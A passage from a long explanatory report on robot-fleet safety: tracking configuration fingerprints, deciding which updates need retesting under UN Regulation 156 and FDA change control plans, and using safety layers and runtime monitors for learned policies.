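| Recalibration within tolerance | False alarm | No flag | No flag |
| New fingertips that engineers wrongly treat as equivalent to the old ones | Flag, if the technician records the part | Missed | Missed |
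| Three components that fail only together, after every pair has passed | Flag | Flag | Missed |
| New controller version that only corrects spelling in log messages | False alarm | False alarm, unless engineers group the versions | False alarm, unless engineers group the versions |
| Cloud planner that changes under the same name | Missed | Missed | Missed |

ABB accepts a more permissive rule than any of these, but only for testing safety zones. Customers can test all the zones with one tool and all the tools with one zone, instead of testing every tool with every zone. With 4 tools and 6 zones, that takes as few as 9 combinations instead of 24. ABB reasons that the zone limits work the same way for every tool. An operator can't assume this of a learned policy, because a different gripper may change the camera image and therefore how the policy moves the arm.

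Grouping harmless differences seems the best default for a large fleet. The pair rule could then help order the queue, so that a reviewer sees configurations with an untested pair first. How much testing each one needs is a separate decision.

### Cases where the fingerprint is hard to interpret

When a cloud model changes but keeps the same name, its fingerprint stays the same, so none of the three rules raises a flag. If the supplier offers neither fixed versions nor notice of changes, the operator can send the model a fixed set of test requests every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. This check is only partial, because the answers may vary even when the model hasn't changed, and a changed model may behave differently only on requests that aren't in the set. The operator could also give the register entry an expiry date, or allow the planner only for tasks where tests have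 shown that the robot stays safe even when the planner gives bad instructions.

When a policy learns on the robot, every update to its weights produces a new hash, so continuous learning would raise flags all day. If all 500 robots learned separately, they would soon have 500 different policies. The operator can avoid this by keeping the policies fixed while the robots collect data, then releasing an updated policy as a numbered version. Alternatively, the operator can register the starting policy, the learning method and the limits on how far the weights may change. This produces fewer flags, but testers would have to show that every policy within those limits is acceptable.

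*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that learning from field data can improve performance while weakening safety constraints that earlier tests had confirmed. *Physical AI* adds that a policy may learn to compensate for a deteriorating machine, such as one with a loose camera mount, and might then reach for the wrong place if a technician tightened the mount. *Physical AI* therefore calls for fresh physical trials of a revised policy, covering the conditions that caused the earlier failures, tasks the robot already did well and the normal range of operating conditions. Engineers should keep these trials separate from the attempts they used in development.

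Even a small edit to a prompt can change its meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not lift a crate over a person" reverses the instruction, so it is risky to treat prompts as equivalent because most of their text is the same. Some prompts also include details that change all the time, such as today's list of orders. For these, the operator can hash the fixed template and specify which values the software may insert. An instruction such as "fetch crate 14" is part of the task, but a standing instruction about how to handle all crates is a component and belongs in the manifest.

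Software can't read the version of every component. The hardware versions of Franka Robotics' FR3 arm and its control box, for example, are on stickers, according to the company's *FR3 Compatibility Matrix*. Someone has to read the stickers and enter the versions. Until then, the manifest should list them as "unknown", and the lookup should treat "unknown" as matching nothing, including another "unknown". Otherwise, two robots with different hardware could have the same fingerprint because nobody had read either one's stickers.

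A robot can also lose stored information. OTTO Motors' *Installing AMR software*, a guide for the company's mobile robots, warns that a fresh installation erases the hardware calibration data unless someone backs it up first. A fleet server that ignored blank fields might not detect the loss.

### Changes that a manifest does not show

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists seven groups of changes that can end a deployment claim (a claim that a robot is fit for a particular use). The table applies that list to a manifest like W-317's.

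| Change on the list | What the manifest would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or replacing a model, or letting it adapt during use | New weights on the robot | A cloud model that changes under the same name |
| Updating a controller, middleware, firmware or a software dependency | New controller or motor firmware | Middleware and dependencies, unless the operator adds them |
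| Replacing or recalibrating a sensor | A new camera revision, or calibration outside the tolerance | Calibration changes within the tolerance |
| Changing tools, payloads, mechanical parts or the workspace | A new gripper revision | Heavier crates or rearranged shelves |
| Changing the network, a cloud service or cybersecurity | Usually nothing | A slower connection or new access rules |
| Introducing new tasks, users, ways of interacting or rules about authority | Nothing | All of these |
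| Incidents, newly discovered hazards or a wider operating domain | Nothing | All of these |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for an impact analysis of each safety-relevant change to determine which safety claims it could affect and therefore which tests must be repeated. An operator can do this analysis only if it hears about the change.

The lookup shows when a task or site is new, because the server searches for both along with the fingerprint, but it doesn't show when the users are new. So if a warehouse hires temporary staff who have never worked near robots, the site manager has to report it. The operator could require managers to fill in a short form before changing the staffing, loads or layout, and could put the site's register entries on hold until an engineer has reviewed the form.

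An incident can change what the operator knows about a configuration even if the robot's components stay the same. After W-317 dropped its crate, an engineer might suspend the pass for c19d…8b at Warehouse B until someone had found the cause. The server would then need to repeat the lookup for every robot with that fingerprint. It should therefore run the procedure when the register changes as well as when a robot's components change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends monitoring the conditions behind a decision throughout the robot's work instead of checking them once at start-up.

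### Grouping flags by fingerprint

The server should open one review for each combination of fingerprint, task and site, and list the affected robots in it. If policy 5 reaches all 500 warehouse robots in one night, flagging each robot separately could produce 500 flags. Policy 5 can form only 30 configurations in this fleet, so at most 30 reviews are needed for one task at one site. If another robot reports one of these fingerprints for the same task and site a week later, the server adds that robot to the existing review.

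Some of these reviews will affect far more robots than others. Suppose all 500 robots do the same task at one site, and 460 of the robots have one of just 5 of the 30 fingerprints. Reviewing those 5 first would cover 92% of the fleet. The other 25 would still need their own decisions, because a pass for a common combination doesn't show that a rare one is safe. The server can list all 30 under "policy 5" so that a reviewer reads the update's description only once.

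Some checks still apply to each robot separately. After a reviewer approves a fingerprint, the server should release only the robots that have reported recently and whose calibration is within tolerance. The review should also list incidents by robot. Three dropped crates in a group of 12 robots may point to a worn part if one robot dropped them all, or to a configuration problem if three robots dropped one each.

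### What existing products check

A brief search found no fleet product that automatically flags untested combinations. This is weak evidence that none exists, because manufacturers may have private tools that do this.

Several products check whether components are compatible, but compatible components may run together without an error even if nobody has tested whether the combination is safe. The development kit for Flexiv's robot arms checks the connected robot's software version at start-up and reports an error if the version is incompatible. Flexiv's *Robot Software Compatibility* pairs version 1.9 of the kit with version 3.11 of the robot software. OTTO Motors requires the software on each robot to match the version of its fleet manager. Franka Robotics publishes a guide that customers use to check their versions themselves.

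Research systems offer more flexible compatibility checks. *Deployment Is Not Destiny* (2026) describes robots that accept unfamiliar components in the field, including software on a USB drive. Before loading it, the robot checks that the software is compatible with its processor and that it has enough disk space and graphics memory. *Nautilus* (2026) describes a robot-learning system that compares what a policy requires with what its test environment provides. The system runs the pair directly, adds an adapter or blocks the pair. If the descriptions of the policy and environment included units, a check like this could catch the earlier mismatch between millimetres and centimetres, but it wouldn't show whether the robot moved safely once the units agreed.

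ABB's safety software comes closest to the procedure described here, but it covers only safety settings, such as speed limits and zones. Customers can divide some of these settings into up to ten protected groups, each with its own checksum. When a checksum changes, the controller records an event, and ABB tells the owner to validate the modified part before using it in production. Groups with unchanged checksums need no new validation, although ABB recommends at least looking over the resulting configuration. A separate safety computer can also compare a robot's checksums with the expected ones. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* describes an add-on for the company's arms that lets external equipment monitor the checksum of their safety settings.

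None of these safety checksums would reveal a new policy running under the same settings. To flag one, an operator would have to add a register and a lookup to its fleet software. Collecting the manifests is easier, and Viam customers, for example, can already script much of it. Filling the register with test results and agreeing which differences to ignore would take more effort.

The operator should also test whether the flags work. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) is a proposed benchmark that includes tasks where a robot must do a job after an upgrade. For fleets, it adds tasks that send work to robots with different software versions. Each scenario specifies which event should trigger a review, so testers can count missing and unnecessary flags. A simpler test is to change a component on a spare robot without telling the reviewers and see whether they get a flag before the robot receives its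 next job.

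## The view that changes should be sorted in advance by their effect on safety

A flag shows that nobody has tested a configuration, but not whether the untested difference could hurt anyone. Supporters of sorting changes in advance argue that most updates don't affect most safety claims. A new gripper, for instance, doesn't change how the planner interprets an instruction. They want the manufacturer, the operator and any approving authority to agree on a procedure before the updates arrive. Agreeing beforehand matters because an engineer facing a release deadline has a reason to call a change minor. Under the procedure, some changes would need only a record, others a few specific tests, and the rest a new approval.

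Vehicle regulators and the US medical device regulator already work roughly this way. Their rules don't cover warehouse robots, but they show how such a procedure works in practice and where people disagree about it.

### Impact analysis, step by step

The sorting depends on an impact analysis of each change, which an operator could do in five steps:

1. Compare the old and new manifests, and write down what changed, including anything in the supplier's release notes that the manifest doesn't show.
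2. List the components that receive data from the changed one, or that depend on its weight, timing or position. Do the same for each of those until the effects stop.
3. Find every safety claim that relies on a component in the list.
4. Decide for each claim whether the existing test results still hold and, if not, which tests to repeat.
5. Put the change in a class under the agreed rules. Record the reasons, who decided, and which earlier version they used for comparison.

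Suppose the warehouse company's approval for lifting crates in Warehouse A relies on four claims: that the arm stops within 25 cm when someone comes too close, that the gripper holds crates of up to 15 kg, that the robot never carries a crate over a person, and that it stays out of the aisles reserved for people. The company is considering three changes.

The first change adds one sentence to the planner's prompt, telling the planner to fetch fragile crates first. This affects the order of the goals but not how the arm reaches each one, so the stopping and grip results still hold. The prompt also contains an instruction not to lift a crate over a person, and a language model may follow an old instruction less reliably after someone adds a new one. The engineers therefore replay a month of old orders through the planner in simulation and look for forbidden routes or lifts. A sentence telling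 the planner to put fragile crates on the top shelf would have needed physical trials, because the robots would have lifted higher than in any test.

The second change is a policy retrained to sort parcels as well as lift crates. Retraining can alter any of the policy's weights, so the engineers can't assume that it handles crates as before. They repeat the crate tests, measure stopping at the new policy's highest speed, and evaluate parcel sorting as a new task. The planner chooses the routes, so the result for the reserved aisles still holds.

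The third change is a gripper that weighs 2 kg more and has softer fingertips. It may hold crates differently, and it also changes what the wrist camera sees. The extra weight makes the arm harder to stop. A simple model of braking gives the stopping distance *d* for a moving mass *m*, speed *v* and braking force *F*:

d = m × v² / (2 × F)

With 20 kg moving at 1 metre per second and a braking force of 50 newtons, the arm stops in 20 cm. With the new gripper it needs 22 cm, which is still under the 25 cm limit. A real arm is more complicated, so the engineers should confirm the figure with a few measured stops.

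| Safety claim | New planner prompt | Policy retrained for parcels | New gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 25 cm | Keep the old result | Repeat at the new top speed | Repeat with the heavier gripper |
| Holds crates of up to 15 kg | Keep the old result | Repeat | Repeat |
| Never carries a crate over a person | Replay old orders | Repeat | Repeat with the new camera view |
| Stays out of reserved aisles | Replay old orders | Keep the old result | Keep the old result |

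The analysis saves a great deal of work when the prompt changes, and much less when the policy or the gripper does. It can also reduce the number of combinations to test. The fleet's fifth policy version created 30 new configurations. Grip doesn't depend on which of the three planners is running, so testers could cover it with 10 combinations (2 controllers × 5 hardware revisions).

All of this depends on the second step. If the engineers overlook a connection, they will keep a result that no longer applies.

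### How UN Regulation 156 sorts vehicle updates

Many countries control vehicle safety through type approval, in which an authority approves a model before the manufacturer sells it. Software updates can change those vehicles after the sale. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) addresses this problem for cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where countries negotiate common vehicle rules, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021.

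The UN (2021) links software to approvals through the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The manufacturer chooses this identifier to represent all the software that matters for approval under one regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so R79SWIN covers the software relevant to approval under Regulation 79, on steering. An inspector can read the number through the vehicle's diagnostic port.

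The fingerprint described earlier changes whenever anyone alters a component in the manifest, but the manufacturer has to change an RXSWIN only when a software modification leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same R79SWIN can therefore run different software, if the manufacturer has concluded that the difference doesn't affect the steering approval. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer must also keep an auditable register of the software versions and their hashes or checksums before and after every update. A robot fleet could use both identifiers, a fingerprint to record every change and an approval number to show whether anyone judged the change significant.

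Before issuing an update, the manufacturer has to identify the target vehicles and check that the update is compatible with their last known software and hardware. It keeps the list of vehicles and the result. The last known configuration can be out of date. Robot W-317 got a new gripper at 09:27 and reported it at 09:50, so a server that checked compatibility between those times would have used the record of the old gripper.

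The manufacturer must then assess and record several points that decide whether the update affects an approval:

- whether other systems depend on the one it is updating;
- whether the update changes any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority used to approve it;
- whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval;
- whether the information filed with the authority needs changing, or the old test results no longer cover the vehicle;
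- whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs to operate safely, or changes the vehicle's functions compared with when its owner registered it.

The question about test results is similar to the one a robot fleet's register is used to answer. The regulation refers to the parameters in the rules for each system and sets no general threshold, such as a percentage change in braking distance. The sorting is therefore only as precise as those rules.

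The manufacturer documents every update for the vehicle type, including those that need no approval. It records the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether it asked an authority to approve the update. The record also includes confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. An investigator can therefore later find an update that the manufacturer misclassified.

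An authority assesses the manufacturer's process for managing updates rather than inspecting each of these decisions as the manufacturer makes it. It issues a certificate that lasts up to three years and checks a sample vehicle to verify that the documented measures exist. It can inspect the process again at any time and withdraw the certificate.

### Disputes over the newer version

Governments and manufacturers mostly accept the idea of sorting updates. In applying the 01 series, an amended version of Regulation 156, they still disagree about the identification numbers and who checks the manufacturer.

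A paper summarised on the *UN R156* page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, interprets the 01 series as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. On this interpretation, a manufacturer that checks one update against its steering, braking and lane-keeping approvals would need three RXSWINs, even if the update changed only one of those systems. The paper also proposes that manufacturers should no longer have to declare every software version change separately, because they would already declare the versions under each regulation.

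A related proposal would add software identification to 13 UN regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026). It would also let manufacturers get separate approvals for the software on registered vehicles and on new ones. That would help when new vehicles get different hardware and the older ones still need updates. A robot fleet with five gripper revisions could face a similar problem. The UN's working party on automated vehicles discussed the proposal in September 2026 and put a revised text on the agenda for its next session, in January 2027.

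The sharpest dispute is over whether the same authority should certify a manufacturer's management system and approve its vehicles. Germany reported a case in which different authorities did the two jobs, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. In March 2026 it proposed requiring one authority to do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The UK replied that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, and that the rule would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. It preferred to let the authorities exchange information.

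In September, industry groups objected that a single-authority rule would make manufacturers get the same system approved two or three times, according to a list of documents from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The same list shows that the working party still adopted amendments on the arrangements between authorities that month. Germany's concern seems reasonable, because an authority that sees only the vehicle can't easily tell how the manufacturer decides which updates are minor. Sharing the records could solve much of that problem without a second certificate.

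Negotiators are also working on rules for vehicles built in stages, such as a lorry whose chassis and body come from different companies. The same problem arises with robots when one company makes the arm, another the hand and a third the policy, because none of them can do the whole impact analysis alone.

### What UN Regulation 185 adds

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted UN Regulation 185 for self-driving vehicles. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's representative said the regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

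A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management over the system's whole life. After deployment, the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting how its vehicles perform, and the vehicles must store safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

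These requirements should make updates easier to sort. If a safety case links each claim to its evidence, engineers who change the brakes can look up which claims rely on a braking test. Monitoring then lets them catch mistakes. If near misses increase after a supposedly minor update, they should reconsider whether it was minor.

Some measurements may reveal such a change before anyone crashes. The European Commission tested two of them on driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash would rank as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That distance is a useful warning sign, but the test concerned individual driving events and did not show that the measure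 can detect the effect of a software update.

Regulation 185's treatment of updates is also unfinished. The group responsible for the regulation has listed "system updates and thresholds" and driving systems built around a single AI model for the next phase of its work, with proposals due by January 2029.

The regulation isn't yet in force. A formal UN notice dated 30 July 2026 still calls it a draft (UN, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by 30 January 2027, six months after the notice. It would then enter into force on the day of adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that isn't possible under the notice's timetable.

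### Predetermined change control plans

The manufacturer of a medical device normally needs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. When it first applies for authorisation, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

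The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make, and whether it will make them on every device or only at some sites. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect.

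A plan for the warehouse fleet might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Described change | Retrain the policy on new crate designs of up to 15 kg, for the same gripper and controller |
| Test protocol | Run 1,000 lifts with crates that the developers didn't use in training. Release the policy only if it drops no more crates than the approved version and always stops within 25 cm |
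| Impact assessment | The policy might get worse at lifting older crates, so half the trials use them |

The company could then release several new policies without negotiating each time. The plan wouldn't cover a policy that sorted parcels or one for a different gripper. If a policy failed the tests, the company couldn't lower the standard to release it.

The US plan is stricter than UN Regulation 156 in one respect. A manufacturer has to name changes before making them, instead of applying general questions to whatever update it has produced, so the plan is less useful for urgent or unexpected fixes. The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act have their own legal tests, based on the idea of a substantial modification.

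Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before Congress passed the law, was an early device with a predetermined change control plan. The software uses AI to guide a nurse or other health worker who is taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI in medical software singled out the manufacturer's use of such a plan. The device is an imperfect precedent for a robot fleet because a person holds the ultrasound probe and can ignore a bad instruction. A robot's policy sends its output towards the motors, so an equivalent plan for a robot would need physical tests and limits on movement.

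### When small changes add up

As with the camera brackets described earlier, a series of small updates can take a robot a long way from the tested version. Suppose the warehouse company repeats its stopping tests only when a change is likely to increase the stopping distance by more than 25%. It then fits the gripper that weighs 2 kg more, installs a policy that moves the arm 10% faster, and updates the controller so that it brakes with 10% less force. The braking formula gives these results:

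| Version of the arm | Stopping distance | Increase over previous version | Increase over tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 20.0 cm | – | – |
| With the heavier gripper | 22.0 cm | 10% | 10% |
| With the faster policy as well | 26.6 cm | 21% | 33% |
| With weaker braking as well | 29.6 cm | 11% | 48% |

None of the three changes exceeds the 25% threshold when engineers compare it with the previous version. Together, though, they increase the arm's stopping distance by almost half, which puts it over the 25 cm limit. Each change might have come from a different supplier with good reason to call it small.

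If the engineers compared each change with the tested version instead, the faster policy would trigger a test. Regulation 156 already takes this approach for some questions, comparing a vehicle's functions with those it had at approval and at registration. The FDA's guidance similarly requires the manufacturer to assess the combined effect of all the changes in a plan.

A fixed point of comparison works well for effects engineers can calculate, such as a change in stopping distance, but less well for effects nobody measures, such as workers gradually trusting the robots more and standing closer to them. The operator can partly address this by scheduling a full evaluation after a set number of changes or a set period, even if every change looked harmless. These evaluations cost money and will often find nothing, but without them the approval may eventually no longer match the robots in use.

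### When manufacturers classify their own updates

A manufacturer knows its product best, but it also saves time and money whenever it decides that an update needs no approval. A dishonest company could abuse this freedom. Even at an honest company, engineers who overlook a problem when writing an update may overlook it again when assessing it.

Having an authority review every update would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would delay security fixes and use up expert time on trivial changes. An authority could instead audit a random sample of the updates that the manufacturer called minor. If 5 out of 100 such updates are misclassified, a sample of 20 has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 50 has about a 97% chance. The auditor would still have to recognise the error, which requires good records and some technical skill.

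The agreed rules can also leave less to judgement. People may argue about whether a change is "significant" enough to need approval, so it is clearer to require at least the crate tests for any new policy weights. Such rules will sometimes require unnecessary tests. That seems acceptable for components that move a heavy arm near people, and the operator can relax a rule later if the records show that the tests never find anything.

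### When nobody can read the change

With ordinary software, an engineer can compare the old and new code line by line and often see what a change will do. Comparing two sets of model weights shows millions or billions of changed numbers, which tell the engineer very little about how behavior will change. For example, a policy retrained on parcels may handle most crates exactly as before but handle a blue crate in poor light differently.

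A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats any retrained model as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before deploying it through the process in Regulation 156. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a more permissive idea, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, in which authorities would oversee how a company manages its data, training, testing and change control instead of re-approving model updates. In the same month Japan warned that driving systems built around a single AI model can be hard to understand, to reproduce and to investigate after an accident.

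The Dutch proposal would spare authorities a growing number of reviews. Its weakness, as Japan's concern shows, is that a company can follow a good process and still not know what a new model will do in an unusual situation. A well-run process makes the company more likely to find a fault, but only tests of the new model provide evidence about that model.

Engineers can still sort changes to learned models by comparing the models' behaviour rather than reading their weights. They could give the old and new policies the same 10,000 recorded situations and examine the cases where the commanded movements differ most. Small differences in all of them would support a lighter set of physical tests. The comparison can't rule out differences in unrecorded situations, and it doesn't show how small differences build up as each movement changes the next camera image.

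It therefore seems safest to assume that retraining affects every claim that relies on the policy. That reduces the benefit of sorting for the components developers update most often. In the warehouse example, only the claim about reserved aisles would be unaffected. The operator could protect more of its results by making fewer claims depend on the policy. If the safety layer limited the arm to the speed used in the stopping tests, a new policy couldn't make it move faster, and the old stopping result would still hold.

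## The view that safety should rest on the robot's behaviour, not its list of components

A list of versions shows what a robot is running, but not whether it is moving safely. Robot W-317 could have an approved fingerprint and still swing a crate too close to someone, because its gripper pads have worn smooth or a supplier has changed the robot's cloud-hosted planner. Another robot might run an untested combination for years without hurting anyone. Supporters of this view want operators to limit what robots can do, monitor what they actually do, and re-evaluate them when their behaviour changes.

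In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) gives a reason to take this view seriously. A robot working in homes, offices or shops will eventually meet a situation that makes its policy fail, however much data developers collect. Agia therefore argues for adding protective mechanisms that operate around the policy after deployment, as well as improving the policy itself.

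Such protection can work at two speeds. A safety layer checks each command before it reaches the motors and reacts within a fraction of a second. Monitors and staged rollouts collect evidence of a problem more slowly, over seconds, days or weeks.

### How a safety layer limits a policy

A policy sends a command, such as a target speed for each joint. The safety layer compares the command and the robot's sensor readings with fixed limits on speed, force, position or distance from people. It then passes the command on, reduces it to a permitted value, or replaces it with a safe response such as a controlled stop.

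The idea is older than learned policies. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) places its safety layer in the same family as the Simplex architecture. Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted one that takes over when a monitored condition fails.

A design like this could, in principle, let developers change a policy without new certification. No policy can make the arm exceed the layer's speed limit, so an assessor who has tested that limit against the worst possible commands doesn't need to know which policy is sending them. The certificate could then cover the safety layer and the hardware but not the policy, which developers could retrain every week.

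This argument depends on the safety layer being independent of the policy. The policy must not be able to change the limits, and a large new model must not slow down the safety software by using too much of a computer they share. The limits must also cover the relevant hazard. A policy that grips too weakly can drop a crate on someone's foot without breaking any speed or distance limit, so a retrained policy would still need grip tests.

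Engineers can write limits in a precise form that software can check. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. A rule might require the robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from people throughout a task. The notation also gives a score for how well the robot kept the rule:

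margin = smallest distance during the task − 0.5 m

If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, one that came within 0.8 metres of someone had a margin of 0.3 metres. If the usual margin falls to 0.05 metres after an update, the robot still meets the rule, but the operator has good reason to investigate.

### Digit 5 and Halos

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without a fence. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the robot uses AI and several sensors to look for people, and a separate safety controller triggers a response if someone comes too close. The robot can move around the person, stop or sit down. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot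 detects. The robot therefore doesn't have to shut down and restart every time someone walks past.

Agility is building part of this system with NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics. NVIDIA (2026) says Digit's human-detection system will use NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos Core, a layer of safety software. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls this arrangement "Inside-Out Safety" because the sensors and computer are on the robot. An "outside-in" system adds equipment elsewhere in the building, such as fixed cameras. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics to add outside-in protection and a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately.

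These are the companies' own claims about a robot that is not yet on general sale. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders* that early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and that international safety standards for industrial humanoids are still developing. Velagapudi describes the NVIDIA computer as part of a safety case that Agility is still putting together.

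In NVIDIA's announcement, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says safety has to be "validated across the entire system". That suggests a customer would need a new certification to replace Digit's policy, and the announcement doesn't say otherwise. Agility plans to have NVIDIA's inspection laboratory examine Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity before outside bodies certify the robot. Halos combines AI computing and safety on one platform, so an assessor would need evidence that a computationally demanding new policy couldn't delay the safety software.

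### Changes that undermine a safety layer

A safety layer can make some policy changes harmless, but it relies on assumptions about the robot's body, brakes and sensors. Suppose a warehouse robot's layer begins to react when a person is 1.15 metres from the gripper. The person walks towards the robot at speed *w* while the arm moves towards the person at speed *v*. The layer takes *t* seconds to react, and the arm, with moving mass *m*, then brakes with force *F*. To avoid contact before the arm stops, the two need to start at least this far apart:

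distance needed = (v + w) × t + m × v² / (2 × F) + w × m × v / F

The terms are the combined distance the arm and the person cover before braking starts, the arm's braking distance, and the distance the person walks while the arm brakes. The earlier braking example used an arm with 20 kg of moving mass, a speed of 1 metre per second and a braking force of 50 newtons. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the distance needed is 0.26 + 0.20 + 0.64 = 1.10 metres. The layer therefore has 5 cm to spare.

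| Change | Distance needed | Is 1.15 m enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 m | Yes |
| New policy asks for 2 m/s, which the layer cuts to 1 m/s | 1.10 m | Yes |
| Gripper or payload is 2 kg heavier | 1.18 m | No |
| Brakes are 10% weaker | 1.19 m | No |
| Tool is 10 cm longer, but the layer has the old length | 1.20 m | No |
| Person detector takes 0.2 seconds longer | 1.62 m | No |

The policy is the only component in the table that an engineer could replace without changing the layer's settings, so the layer would save the most work in a fleet that often retrains its policies and rarely changes its hardware. Digit 5 has interchangeable grippers and can lift 22.7 kg, according to techAU. The robot weighs 129 kg, so a full load increases the total mass by about 18%. With the same braking force, the stopping distance would increase by the same proportion, and a walking robot also has to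 keep its balance while it stops.

A learned person detector creates a different problem, because the safety layer can't respond to someone the detector misses. Suppose engineers retrain the detector to recognise people carrying boxes, and it gets worse at recognising people crouching. The speed and distance limits are unchanged, but the robot may no longer slow down for a worker kneeling at a bottom shelf. Even a small difference in the miss rate matters across a large fleet. If 500 robots each pass 20 people a day, a detector that misses one person in 10,000 misses about one a day, and one that misses one in 5,000 misses about two.

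Operators should therefore include the layer's software, settings and detector in the manifest, and require new tests when any of them changes. They also need to repeat the relevant tests when the hardware or payload changes. The behavioural view can reduce the number of components that matter for a particular safety claim, but operators still need a component list.

### A simulated shield that stopped the robot

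Even with the right components, engineers can set up a safety layer badly and fail to notice. Qin and colleagues built a shield, a software safety layer, for simulated robot arms. It limited speed, kept the arm inside a workspace and out of a forbidden zone, and was supposed to limit force. They tested it on six tasks, including stacking blocks, fitting a nut onto a peg and using two arms to put a peg in a hole.

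The researchers ran each task 50 times with the shield on and 50 times with it off. In both conditions, they injected bursts of unsafe commands that would make the arm move too fast, leave the workspace or push down sharply. The shield reduced violations by 98 to 100% on the five single-arm tasks and by 34.9% on the two-arm task. On the single-arm tasks, it took only about 0.03 milliseconds to check each command.

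With the shield on, however, the robots never completed a task. The researchers had put the forbidden zone, a square 10 cm wide, in the middle of the workspace. The software added an 8 cm margin on every side, so the arm had to cross a square 26 cm wide to do its work. Whenever the monitored point on the arm was inside this larger square, the shield replaced the entire command with zeros, even if the command would have moved the arm out. Depending on the task, the shield discarded 75 to 100% of commands, so there were few violations mainly because the arm hardly moved.

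In an earlier version of the test, the shield also misread the arm's position. It looked up the position under a name that the simulator's software never filled in, and got the default coordinates of zero. Those coordinates lay inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every command wherever the arm was. The researchers then supplied the real positions, but the zone was so badly placed that the shield still stopped the arm.

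The original evaluation missed both faults because it recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. A shield that blocked every command would have rated best by those measures.

The experiment gives weak evidence about how much the shield reduced task success. With the shield off, the robots had no successes on five of the six tasks, and on four tasks the researchers used untrained policies. On the remaining task, which used two arms, turning the shield on reduced the success rate from 2%, or one attempt in 50, to zero. The share of discarded commands is better evidence that the shield was stopping the robot. The researchers haven't tested a corrected shield, so the study doesn't show how much a well-configured one would reduce performance.

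The two-armed task also shows how a shield can fail on different hardware. The software monitored only the first arm, so 3,973 violations remained, compared with 6,099 when the shield was off. The supposed force limit, though set in newtons, was really a second speed limit, because the software calculated the value from the commanded movement and never read a contact force.

Qin and colleagues recommend checking that a shield allows a known safe movement before testing it against unsafe ones. Engineers should also compare the position the shield receives with the robot's actual position, and report task completion as well as violations. An operator could repeat these checks whenever it changes a tool, adds an arm or moves a robot to a site with a different layout.

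### Monitors for erratic movement and stalled progress

A robot can stay within all its limits and still fail, for example by hesitating between two routes or pushing a chair in the wrong direction. Runtime monitors check for such failures while the robot is working. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, has one detector for erratic movement and another for stalled progress.

The detector for erratic movement compares successive plans where they overlap. Many learned policies plan several movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. The plans for those moments should be similar if the policy is working normally. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right is more likely to fail.

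Two plans may also differ because the policy chooses at random between good options. Sentinel therefore samples many possible plans each time and compares the two groups statistically. It adds up the differences during the task:

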